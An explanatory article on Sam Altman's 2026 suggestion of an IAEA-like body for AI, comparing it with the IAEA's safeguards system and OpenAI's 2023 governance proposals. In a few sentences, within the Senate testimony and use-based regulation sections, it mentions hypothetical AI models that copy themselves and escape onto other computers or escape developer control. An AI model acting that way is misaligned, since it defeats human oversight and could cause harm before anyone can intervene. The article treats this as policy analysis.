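# Sam Altman's February 2026 call for an IAEA-like body for AI

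## What is the IAEA, and what was the New Delhi summit?

On 19 February 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an international summit in New Delhi that the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate on artificial intelligence (AI). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a UN-linked body in Vienna that promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, competes with Google, Anthropic and others to build the most capable AI models, so an international body for such models would deal with OpenAI, among other companies.

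The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology, sends out inspectors, lets governments vote on what the inspectors find, and can refer a case to the UN Security Council. People who cite it as a model for AI may have different functions in mind, and an IAEA-like body for AI might copy only one of them.

### An agency with two jobs

The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, came into force on 29 July 1957. Eighteen states had to ratify it first, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), part of the NPT Briefing Book's collection of documents on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, reproduces the text. Under Article II, the agency must "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not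 further any military purpose.

Promotion comes first in that article, and it gives states a reason to join. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five arms-control and export-control arrangements for lessons about AI. One lesson is that such agreements attract members by offering them benefits, which in the IAEA's case means support for peaceful nuclear energy.

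The IAEA's checks are called safeguards and consist of declarations, material accounting and inspections. Under its 1957 Statute, the agency could apply safeguards to its own projects, and to others only when states asked. The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party renounces nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards. In return, the treaty promises access to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties undertake to pursue talks on disarmament. According to *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a tutorial from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), safeguards began in the 1950s as a condition of supply deals and became compulsory for non-nuclear-weapon states only with the treaty.

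The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, though they voluntarily let inspectors into some civilian plants. An AI agreement with the same terms would therefore exempt the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. IAEA membership does not require a country to accept full inspection, and India, the host of the 2026 summit, has belonged to the agency since 1957 without ever joining the NPT. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions* lists India among the members of the agency's governing board for 2025–26.

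Two assemblies of states, the General Conference and a governing board, run the IAEA. The General Conference meets every year, and each member has one vote. It approves the budget and the choice of Director General, elects most of the board, and can suspend a member's rights by a two-thirds majority if the board recommends it. CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* listed 181 member states in December 2025. States can also leave. North Korea joined in 1974 and withdrew in 1994, according to the IAEA's *List of Member States*.

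The Board of Governors is smaller than the General Conference and matters more from day to day. It has 35 member states and meets five times a year. The Statute guarantees places to the states most advanced in nuclear technology. The outgoing Board names ten of them, and if any of eight world regions has no state among the ten, it adds the most advanced state from that region. Wasil and colleagues report that in practice this fills 13 seats, and the General Conference elects members to the other 22 for two-year terms, with regional quotas. Most decisions need only a simple majority of the members voting, and nobody has a veto. The Board also appoints the Director General, who heads a staff of about 2,500 and may not take instructions from any government. Rafael Grossi has held the post since December 2019.

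### How a safeguards case runs

A case starts with the state's own declarations. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard type for NPT members without nuclear weapons, the state sends the IAEA a first report of its nuclear material and then reports any changes. It must also provide the designs of its nuclear facilities, including those of any new plant as soon as the authorities decide to build it.

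Inspectors then check the declaration. According to an IAEA overview of safeguards, they audit a plant's records, compare them with the state's reports and verify the stock of material. They rely on tamper-proof seals and cameras between visits, and can take environmental samples to detect traces of undeclared material. Routine inspections are the most common type. Some are unannounced, but they are limited to the "strategic points" through which the agency expects nuclear material to flow. The agency may carry out a special inspection if the state's information and explanations are not enough for it to do its job.

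These checks work best on facilities that a state has declared. In the 1990s, the discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme showed that a government could keep secret plants off its list. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which a state can sign on top of its basic agreement. It gives inspectors access to every part of the nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste sites, usually on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting.

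The work follows a yearly cycle, which the IAEA's *Safeguards explained* divides into four parts. Staff review the information they hold on a state, choose measures to suit it, carry them out, and draw a conclusion about whether the state has kept its commitments.

Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors report any violation they find to the Director General, who sends the report to the Board. If the Board finds that the state has failed to comply, it calls on the state to correct the violation and reports the case to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Governments vote on whether to make that report, although the Statute makes it sound automatic, and they may vote on the finding and on the report to the Council at different times. By NTI's count, the Board has reported Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

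Once the IAEA has reported a state's violation, it has few powers left. It can cut off its own assistance, ask for the return of material and equipment, and suspend the state's membership rights. These measures hurt only a government that values what the agency provides. Trade restrictions, asset freezes and military action are left to the Security Council, where the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers each hold a veto.

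Iran's case, still open in late 2026, has gone through all of these stages. Inspectors spent years asking about uranium traces at sites that Iran had not declared. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The Board sent the matter to the Security Council in another resolution, passed on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Reuters). Russia, China and Niger voted against it. Murphy thought concrete action was unlikely because Russia and China can each veto penalties on the Security Council.

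The same procedure had a different result after the Board reported Iran in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Twenty years later, the agency reported Iran again, but Russia and China, which could have vetoed the earlier measures and did not, opposed even the decision to report.

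The case also shows what inspectors can find out and how much they depend on access. Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. This needed little further enrichment to reach weapons grade, roughly 90%, and would then be enough for ten bombs. The agency no longer knows how much of it survives. Iran's ambassador to the agency has said that the strikes made safe access to the sites "materially impossible", and its president has offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Grossi asked for immediate access at a Security Council meeting in October, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported that the inspectors were still waiting on 19 November.

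### The summit in New Delhi

The Indian government hosted the India AI Impact Summit from 16 to 20 February 2026. Published dates differ, even on government sites. Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) has it ending on 21 February, and NeGD's blog post *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with Adoption of New Delhi Declaration* gives 18–19 February. The correct closing date is the 20th. On the evening of the 21st, the state broadcaster's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026) reported that the summit had ended the day before. The accompanying exhibition stayed open until the 21st because the government extended it by a day, as announced in News On AIR's *Govt extends India AI Impact Expo to Feb 21* (2026). The summit's non-binding declaration also came out late on the 21st, which probably added to the confusion.

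The New Delhi summit was the fourth in a series of global AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. More than 150 officials, executives and academics met there, according to the Atlantic Council (2025), and the countries present warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI. Seoul followed in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. New Delhi was the first host in the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

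The summits' theme changed from "safety" at Bletchley Park to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. An Indian minister of state explained the host's reasoning in a speech at the UN two months before the New Delhi summit, reproduced in the Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *A Curtain Raiser to the AI Impact Summit* (2025). The minister called Bletchley's concern with the risks of advanced AI "a necessary starting point", but said that for billions of people the question was now whether AI improved their health care, farming and schools. Success would no longer depend on the number of declarations signed, but on whether lives improved.

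Safety remained on the programme as one of seven themes. IndiaAI's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 Background Note* largely treats safety as giving every country the technical tools to test and audit AI systems, and warns against relying solely on regulatory instruments "that may stifle innovation". Altman's call for urgent regulation and an international agency was quite different from this approach, though it is harder to judge how out of place it sounded at the summit. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by summit participants, found the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", but also described panels on safety testing and a presentation by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the science. IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* (2026), published by an association of privacy professionals,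 reported much more talk of global cooperation than its writer had expected, almost a return to the discussions at Bletchley Park.

The summit's scale was new. Brookings put the number of people admitted at 300,000. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's electronics and IT minister, said the exhibition had more than 500,000 visitors (News On AIR, *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement*, 2026). Digital India later gave a figure of about 600,000 people attending in person. These totals may not count the same thing, and most attendees took no part in any negotiation. Altman spoke on February 19, when the exhibition admitted only invited guests.

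Delegations came from more than 100 countries. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reports that the leaders of India, Brazil, France and Spain attended, as did UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios. Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company Alphabet and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were there too. Chinese attendance was low because the dates overlapped with the Chinese New Year. OpenAI opened an office in Mumbai. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also agreed to become the first customer of a new data-centre business at the Indian firm Tata Consultancy Services. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

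### Three terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Last year's frontier model may be ordinary today, so a rule that covers "frontier models" needs a way to decide which models currently count.

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in most domains. In 2023, OpenAI described it as well beyond artificial general intelligence, its older goal of systems that match or beat people at most economically valuable work.

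Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Engineers often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The largest training runs take more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Nolan, the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

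## What did Altman say in New Delhi?

Altman's speech lasted just under eight minutes. He spent about twenty seconds on regulation, shortly before the end, and the sentence about the IAEA took twelve. There are two machine-made transcripts. The captions on a Dailymotion video are cleaner than Digital Watch Observatory's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), which has several errors. For example, where the captions have Altman saying that no AI lab and no AI system can deliver a good future alone, the other transcript has two muddled sentences about a world where nobody has to worry about safety. The two differ by only a word or so on the IAEA, so his wording there is not in doubt.

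### From superintelligence to jobs

Altman opened by praising India, where he said more than 100 million people use ChatGPT every week, over a third of them students. He then said OpenAI believed the world "may" be about two years from "early versions of true superintelligence", a forecast on which the rest of the speech depends. If so, he said, more of the world's "intellectual capacity" could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. He called this an extraordinary statement and added that "of course we could be wrong".

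These are two different predictions. The one about superintelligence concerns how capable a single system is. Altman's examples were running a major company better than any executive, "certainly me", and doing better research than the best scientists. He expected superintelligence to do this "at some point on its development curve", which might be well after the early versions. The prediction for 2028 is about a total, so a very large number of merely competent systems could make it come true. Altman did not explain how anyone would measure that total. The only evidence he gave in the speech was progress since his previous visit, a little over a year earlier, when systems struggled with high-school mathematics. He said they now do research-level mathematics and derive new results in theoretical physics.

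Altman said OpenAI had three core beliefs about how to prepare for superintelligence. The first was that democratisation of AI is "the only fair and safe path forward" and that centralising it "in one company or country could lead to ruin". He said some people would accept "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer", but he rejected that bargain and doubted that anyone had to make it.

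In the same passage he said that people would probably need superintelligence to help work out new governance mechanisms, so that this happens fairly and access to compute does not become extremely unequal. That is hard to reconcile with the end of the speech, where he called regulation urgent, because a superintelligence cannot help design rules that are needed before it exists. Altman may have had two sets of rules in mind, safeguards for now and a fair division of AI's benefits later, but he did not separate them.

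The second belief was in what he called AI resilience, a society's ability to withstand the harm that AI makes possible. He did not offer this as a substitute for building safe systems or for solving "difficult technical alignment challenges" (getting AI to do what people intend). As an example, he said that very capable biological models will be available open source, for anyone to download, and could help people create new pathogens. He wanted a society-wide defence against this.

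Third, Altman said that AI would not develop exactly as anyone predicted, so many people should have a stake in shaping it. He listed some issues that nobody yet knows how to think about: a superintelligence aligned with a dictator, countries using AI to fight new kinds of war, and new social contracts. At this point he asked only for more understanding and public debate, not for an international body, although war between countries is an obvious subject for one.

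Altman said all three beliefs supported "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing each new level of capability so that society can use it and adjust before the next one comes. He said this had worked "surprisingly well so far". It is also how OpenAI brings products to market, and Altman did not say who would decide whether society had been given enough time.

Altman was mostly optimistic about the economy. He said AI and robots would make many things much cheaper, and that perhaps only government policy would limit how far prices could fall. He expected current jobs to suffer, since it will be "very hard to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs most AI. But he said people care more about other people than about machines, and he was confident that they would keep finding useful things to do.

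Altman then returned to the subject of power, saying that AI companies' visions of the future come down to "either unilateral control or decentralized power". He said that sharing control means accepting that some things will go wrong, so that one thing does not go "mega-wrong" and leave the world under permanent totalitarian control.

### Twenty seconds on regulation

Altman qualified that argument by saying that regulation and safeguards were obviously and urgently needed, as with other powerful technologies. His next sentence made the news: "In particular, we expect the world may need something like the IAEA". He said the body would be for "international coordination of AI" and should especially have "the ability to rapidly respond to changing circumstances".

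Altman applied the word "urgently" to regulation and safeguards. He was much less definite about the agency, saying that the world "obviously" needs regulation but that OpenAI "expects" it "may" need "something like" the IAEA. A listener could still fairly feel that some of the urgency carries over, because the words "in particular" present the agency as an example of what the world needs. In this statement, Altman neither asked any government to found such a body nor committed OpenAI to accepting its decisions.

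The stated purpose, "coordination", is also weaker than the comparison with the IAEA suggests. The IAEA promotes nuclear technology and inspects it, and "coordination" describes neither job well. A coordinating body for AI might hold meetings, pass on warnings or help countries write compatible rules. It might also send inspectors if its members agreed, but Altman never mentioned inspectors. Most people associate the IAEA with inspections, so they are likely to assume he did.

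Rapid response is the only feature Altman described, and it could mean at least two things. One is an emergency service for when a dangerous model escapes control or someone misuses one. The other is a way to change the rules quickly as models improve. His next sentence was about technology improving "at a rapid pace", which slightly favours the second reading. The two would need different institutions, because an emergency service needs staff on call and permission to act inside a country, while fast rule-making needs members to accept changes they have not each ratified. The IAEA is a surprising model for either, since its inspectors questioned Iran for years before the Board made a finding.

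Almost everything else about the body is missing from the speech:

- what powers it would have, such as inspecting, licensing or punishing
- the threshold of capability or compute at which its rules would begin to apply
- who would belong to it, and whether companies or only states would answer to it
- who would pay
- whether it would rest on a treaty, a UN decision or something looser
- when it should start work

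If early superintelligence could arrive in about 2028, as forecast, a body meant to help the world prepare would have to exist before then, but Altman did not draw this conclusion. An eight-minute keynote leaves little room for detail, and OpenAI had published a fuller version of the idea in 2023. But Altman did not refer to that version in New Delhi or show that he still supported its details.

### How the press reported it

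An early report by the news agency AFP, which The Standard ran in Hong Kong, said Altman had told the summit that the world "urgently" needs to regulate AI and that an organisation similar to the IAEA "could be set up" to coordinate the work. *OpenAI's Altman tells leaders regulation 'urgently' needed* (2026), a later AFP story in Hürriyet Daily News, kept the call for regulation but left out the proposed organisation. It also noted that Altman had warned a year earlier that too tight an approach could hold the United States back in the AI race.

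Several outlets dropped Altman's "may" from their summaries or headlines. NDTV's *Sam Altman, At Delhi Summit, Shares One Thing He Agrees With Others* (2026) reports that he "said the world needs a body similar to" the IAEA, although it also quotes him saying "may need". Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him accurately, but its headline reads "Altman Calls For Global AI Regulator". Joshi (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman calls for global AI regulator at AI Impact Summit*, condensed the Outlook India story for the news app Inshorts, keeping the headline's claim but omitting the quotation with "may".

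"Regulator" changes the meaning of the remark as well as its strength, because a regulator makes or enforces binding rules and a coordinating body need not. *Urgent need for AI regulation as global society is put to test* (Hersey, 2026), written for the regulatory news service MLex, likewise reported that Altman expected the sector to need a "regulatory structure" similar to the IAEA. Digital Watch Observatory's *Altman urges urgent AI regulation* said he suggested a body "to oversee advanced AI systems", though he had not mentioned oversight. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* came closer by describing a global body "to coordinate artificial intelligence governance", but it too said he called for one.

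Some coverage also changed what Altman had called urgent. Anochie (2026), in *The Global Governance of AGI and the Tipping Point of Superintelligence*, put "The Urgent Call for an 'IAEA for AI'" at the top of a TechStory article, applying the word to the agency. QOSHE's *OpenAI's Altman* (2026), a copy of the first AFP report, had a headline about regulation "similar to nuclear safeguards". Altman had used "safeguards" to mean protective measures in general, but a reader who knows the IAEA's technical meaning would misread the headline as saying he had asked for inspections.

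Reporters were also careless with the superintelligence forecast. Hersey reported that it was "only a couple of years away", leaving out "may" and "early versions". The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, also omitted "may" from what it printed as a direct quotation. It changed the warning that centralisation "could lead to ruin" to say that it "can be a deeply undesirable future". Altman said "desirable future" in the next sentence of the speech, so the reporter probably merged the two sentences.

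Much of the coverage was about other things. *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) led with Altman's remark about executives. Fortune (2026) reported that an awkward moment between Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei went viral. The two rivals did not hold hands for the photograph when Prime Minister Narendra Modi gathered the heads of AI companies on stage.

### Can one oppose centralisation and want a central body?

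About five minutes after warning that centralised AI could lead to ruin, Altman suggested that the world might need a single international agency for it. The two positions can be reconciled, because his warning was about one company or one country controlling the technology, and many governments could share control of an agency. The agency need not build or own any AI models, just as the IAEA does not run the world's power reactors. If it were run like the IAEA's Board, where no member has a veto, it could stop any one company or country from using AI to dominate the rest, which Altman said he feared. Even a firm believer in spreading power might want such a body, much as people who favour competitive markets usually want some authority to break up monopolies.

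This defence is reasonable, but Altman made only part of it in the speech. He gave the agency no means of restraining anyone. If it only coordinates, a company or country that is far ahead can ignore it. If it can inspect a laboratory and halt its work, it becomes a centre of power that someone has to keep in check, and Altman did not say who. His choice between "unilateral control" and "decentralized power" also leaves out the obvious third option, a group of governments with joint authority over the strongest developers.

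The example of pathogens is harder to reconcile with Altman's case for sharing control, which is that many small failures are better than one enormous one. That argument works if the enormous failure comes from too much power in too few hands. But someone with very little power could cause an enormous failure by using a freely available model to make a new pathogen, and wider access makes that more likely. Altman's answer was resilience. A strong enough defence might keep such attacks small, but he did not connect this danger with the agency.

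The nuclear comparison has the same difficulty. The NPT is meant to keep nuclear weapons from spreading beyond five states, which is not democratisation. The IAEA also helps countries without nuclear industries use the technology in medicine, farming and power generation, and this role fits the speech much better. An AI agency might similarly spread the useful applications and restrict the dangerous ones. That would be a coherent proposal, and it would suit a summit whose Indian hosts cared most about access. Altman did not propose it, and doing so would have required him to say which kinds of AI should not be democratised.

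Because Altman heads OpenAI, it also matters whether he uses "democratisation" to mean wider access to AI or shared control over it. The day before the speech, OpenAI (2026) launched OpenAI for India, a programme to expand access to AI and build computing infrastructure with Indian partners, starting with the Tata Group. Hundreds of millions of people could use ChatGPT while OpenAI alone decided how to build it. Altman seemed aware of this objection. He said that tools and wealth were not enough and that people also needed "agency and power", but he did not say how they would get power over a company like his.

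### His other remarks that week

Altman had used "agency" in a narrower sense a few days before. In a Times of India article published on 15 February and summarised in New Kerala's *Sam Altman Champions 'Democratic AI' in India, Announces Major Expansion* (2026), he set out three conditions for spreading the benefits of AI: access, adoption and agency. Agency there meant the ability and confidence to use AI to learn, build and make decisions, and did not include a say in how companies develop the technology. The nearest he came to regulation was a remark about trust, quoted by Deccan Herald, that "safety and reliability have to keep pace with capability". The priorities he listed were AI literacy, computing and energy infrastructure, and putting AI to use in real organisations.

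Around the summit, Altman spoke to journalists mainly about India as a market and about employment. LatestLY (2026) reported his complaint about "AI washing", meaning companies blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. He also met Modi, and both posted about it on X. Altman wrote of "the incredible energy around AI in India", according to Northeast Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs* (2026). In his reply, which the Prime Minister's Office (2026) published, Modi invited the world to invest in India's young talent.

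Altman sounded more worried in an hour-long interview on 20 February at Express Adda, an event run by the Indian Express newspaper, than he had on the summit stage. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* quotes him as expecting "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", which he found "stressful and anxiety-inducing". A takeoff is a period in which AI improves very quickly, in part because AI helps with the research, and Altman said OpenAI's internal models were already speeding up its work. He said superintelligence was "not that far off", but he expected AI to affect jobs more slowly than some in the industry predict, because societies have inertia. If he is right about both, regulation would be harder, because the models would improve quickly while most voters and politicians saw little change.

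Two anonymous online summaries of the interview cover his remarks on power, and neither mentions an international agency. According to VibeCodeHQ's *Sam Altman*, his advice for Xi Jinping, Modi, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump was to democratise the technology, and he admitted that not all of them would listen. He also said that the serious AI labs were willing to cooperate on safety, which they could do without a new agency.

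In Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), Altman said that he felt "increasingly radicalized" about spreading power widely, and complained that people use the fear of AI going wrong "to justify a surveillance state". He probably meant governments watching their citizens, which is different from inspecting data centres. But an agency that could find a secret AI project would have to monitor a good deal of private computing, and Altman did not say how much monitoring he would accept.

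## How does the remark compare with OpenAI's 2023 proposals?

Altman had been citing the IAEA as a model for AI for almost three years before the 2026 summit. He mentioned it at a US Senate hearing in May 2023, and six days later he and two colleagues described an IAEA-like body in a blog post. In June he repeated the comparison on a world tour that included New Delhi. The 2023 versions are far more detailed than the 2026 speech, but they differ on some important points, including whether the world needs an international organisation.

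### Three ideas for governing superintelligence

OpenAI published the blog post, *Governance of superintelligence*, on 22 May 2023. It is about 800 words long, and Altman wrote it with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. They thought it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would outdo experts in most fields and be as productive as one of the largest corporations. They wrote that "we can't just be reactive" because AI might threaten humanity's survival. They cited nuclear energy and synthetic biology as other technologies that call for such foresight.

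OpenAI's 2023 proposals began with coordination among the leading developers to keep the work safe and help society adapt to the results. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how much the capability of frontier models grows each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement.

A joint project would end much of the competition between OpenAI and its rivals, while a cap would let them keep competing but limit how fast AI capability could grow. A cap would also require a yearly figure and an agreed way to measure capability. The 2023 proposals included neither, though OpenAI's leaders returned to the idea of a limit in late 2026.

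Next came the international authority, "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", which they thought the world was "likely to eventually need".

The last idea was technical research into making a superintelligence safe, which OpenAI called an open question. The authority would depend on this research, because nobody can write a good safety standard for a system without knowing what would make it safe.

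### How the authority would work

The authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, test whether they met safety standards and require audits. It could also restrict how far a developer deployed a system and set its level of security.

OpenAI's 2023 proposal borrows the IAEA's inspections but leaves out its promotion of peaceful uses. It also goes beyond the IAEA's powers, because the proposed authority would cover "any effort", which in practice mostly means companies rather than states, and could limit what they released. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* cites TechCrunch's point that a body modelled on the IAEA might be unable to shut down a company that broke the rules, though it could monitor bad actors. The powers OpenAI listed are closer to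 those of a national drug or aviation regulator.

OpenAI hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make its plan workable. Large training runs need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are easier for outsiders to see than software. But a developer who found a way to use less of either would be harder to spot.

OpenAI's 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence" proposed that the agency concentrate on existential risk and leave matters "such as defining what an AI should be allowed to say" to individual countries. This was politically sensible, since governments that disagree about free speech might still agree that nobody should build an uncontrollable machine.

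Companies and open-source projects working below the threshold would not need licences or audits of this kind. OpenAI put the threshold well above the models of 2023, whose risks it compared to those of other internet technologies. But it gave no figure for the threshold, and The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* noted that the company did not specify what "superintelligence" meant, beyond AI dramatically more capable than artificial general intelligence. This is a serious gap because the proposed agency's authority would start at that threshold.

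The route to the agency had three stages:

1. Companies voluntarily adopt parts of what it might one day require.
2. Individual countries put the requirements into their own rules.
3. An international authority takes charge of every project above the threshold.

"Governance of superintelligence" set no dates and did not say what would move the world from one stage to the next. OpenAI could have begun the voluntary stage at once, but the post listed no requirements that the company would adopt.

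OpenAI's 2023 proposals also called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems and for people around the world to decide democratically on the limits within which AI operates. OpenAI said it did not know how to design a mechanism for this but planned to experiment.

The post ends by asking why anyone should build superintelligence at all. OpenAI expected it to bring great benefits and thought that stopping it would be risky and difficult. Because the cost of building it was falling every year and more groups were trying, a ban would need "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail.

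This argument also counts against OpenAI's own proposal, because an authority over "any effort" above a threshold has to find every such effort, and falling costs make that harder too. The best answer is that developers who can get permission have less reason to hide than those who face a ban. The authority would then need less surveillance, but some developers would still prefer secrecy to inspection.

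### What Altman told the Senate

Altman had described a national version on 16 May, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the AI industry. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English, and Altman proposed these:

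- a new agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the licence away
- safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers
- audits by independent experts, as well as checks by the company and the agency

When Senator Richard Durbin pointed out that an American agency could do nothing about AI from abroad, Altman said he knew that calling for something global "sounds naive", but "we've done it before with the IAEA". He argued that the United States could set international standards that other countries "would need to collaborate with", because few chips are good enough to train the best models, the supply chain is narrow, and the United States has power over the companies involved.

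When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed him on China, Altman said the answer "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", as long as some set of controls had global effect. Six days later he signed a post calling for an international authority. A US-led system could grow into one, much as nuclear safeguards grew out of supply deals. But other governments might well object to rules the US wrote and enforced through its control of chips. Altman did not discuss in the Senate how those governments would get a vote.

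Altman was more precise about the threshold at the hearing than in the post. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law should define what it covers, Altman said the easiest way was to set an amount of compute, which would have to change over time and might fall as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, which he considered harder but more accurate. Off the cuff, he gave two examples: a model that can influence a person's behaviour or beliefs, and one that can help create new biological agents.

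The example about beliefs shows how hard it is to set such a threshold. Marcus had already told the senators about research suggesting that opinionated chatbots change their users' views, so this test might have covered models already on sale. Yet Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not for "what these models are capable of today".

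He also opposed the six-month pause in training that Marcus and thousands of others had requested in an open letter. Altman said developers should have to meet safety standards and pass audits, and he did not want "a calendar-clock pause". The annual cap in OpenAI's post would slow progress without halting it, but it would also tie development to the calendar.

### The 2023 tour

Altman spent much of the next month abroad. In a talk reported on 24 May, he said that regulators should find a balance between America's hands-off tradition and Europe's more active approach, and that he wanted open-source AI to thrive (Fortune, 2023). In Abu Dhabi on 6 June, he cited the IAEA as a model of how the world had agreed to put guard rails around a "very dangerous technology". According to Euronews' *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (2023), he called his message "nuanced", because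 AI is "not that dangerous today but it can get dangerous fast". He hoped that the United Arab Emirates could "play a real role".

The next day, at an event in New Delhi organised by the Indian newspaper the Economic Times, Altman was asked about regulating AI like atomic energy. He called for audits, licences and safety tests before deployment, according to Business Insider's report, *Sam Altman says he worries making ChatGPT was 'something really bad'*. He mentioned none of the three when he brought up the IAEA in the same city in 2026.

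Altman also named a more extreme risk. BOOM's *'Some Jobs Are Going To Go'* quotes him as saying "This is an existential risk" and adding that if governments could not come together, "we will ask the companies to do it". OpenAI's post had presented voluntary action by companies as a first step towards an agency, but he now presented it as a substitute in case governments failed. That is a much weaker arrangement, since a company can abandon a voluntary promise.

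Altman hoped India would take part. India held the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, that year, and he said it could play a major role in shaping global rules, as Phartiyal (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research*. He met Modi on 8 June and said afterwards that they had discussed the need to think about global regulation, according to Inc42's *Discussed AI Opportunities, Regulations During Meeting With PM Modi*.

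The Indian government's public response was polite but cool. In May, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a minister of state for electronics and IT, had said "more power to it" if a "United Nations of AI" ever came about, but that India would still do what was right for its own citizens. He took the same position on 9 June, the day after Altman met Modi, and said that India would regulate AI "through the prism of user harm" (Das, 2023, *Sam Altman meets PM Modi*). Harm to users is a more immediate concern than human extinction, and a government can address much of it through national law. India's priorities at the 2026 summit were similarly practical.

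### The criticisms and Altman's replies

The most common criticism was that regulation would serve OpenAI's interests. At the Senate hearing, Josh Hawley said that agencies usually come under the control of the industries they are supposed to regulate. Marcus warned of rules that do little except "keep out the little players", because only large companies can afford to comply. Ravit Dotan, who runs an AI ethics lab at the University of Pittsburgh, said that smaller AI companies shared this worry, according to International Business Times.

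Altman said regulation should exempt small companies. He told the Senate that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. When someone at the New Delhi event asked whether he wanted regulation to keep out competitors, he said, "The only regulation we're calling for is on people like ourselves" (Patel, 2023, *India should take lead on global AI regulations, OpenAI's Altman says*). The Hindu quoted a slightly different version, "on ourselves and people bigger".

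The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about small companies, but only while they stay small. A start-up that wants to compete with OpenAI's best model would eventually have to cross the threshold and get a licence from an agency that had learned to regulate by supervising OpenAI. The exemption also doesn't address Hawley's objection, because an agency that regulates only a handful of companies could easily grow too close to them.

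OpenAI also wasn't quite calling for its own regulation, at least for the time being. If the threshold was above every 2023 model, the new authority would initially have had no companies to regulate. But Altman did support some measures for existing models. When Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested that independent laboratories test models and publish the results like nutrition labels, Altman called it "a great idea".

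Montgomery wanted to deal with present harms first. She argued for regulating particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and for relying on existing agencies to avoid delay. Hirono doubted that this would be enough, because the same general-purpose tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. This problem with use-based rules is worse for the dangers OpenAI had in mind, because a model that could escape its developer's control might cause harm before anyone had put it to a particular use.

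Hawley suggested letting people harmed by AI companies sue them instead of creating an agency. Altman thought they already could, and said clearer laws would be good. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more. Lawsuits might still make companies more careful about medical or election misinformation, but they are a poor remedy for an existential catastrophe because there may be no survivors to file them.

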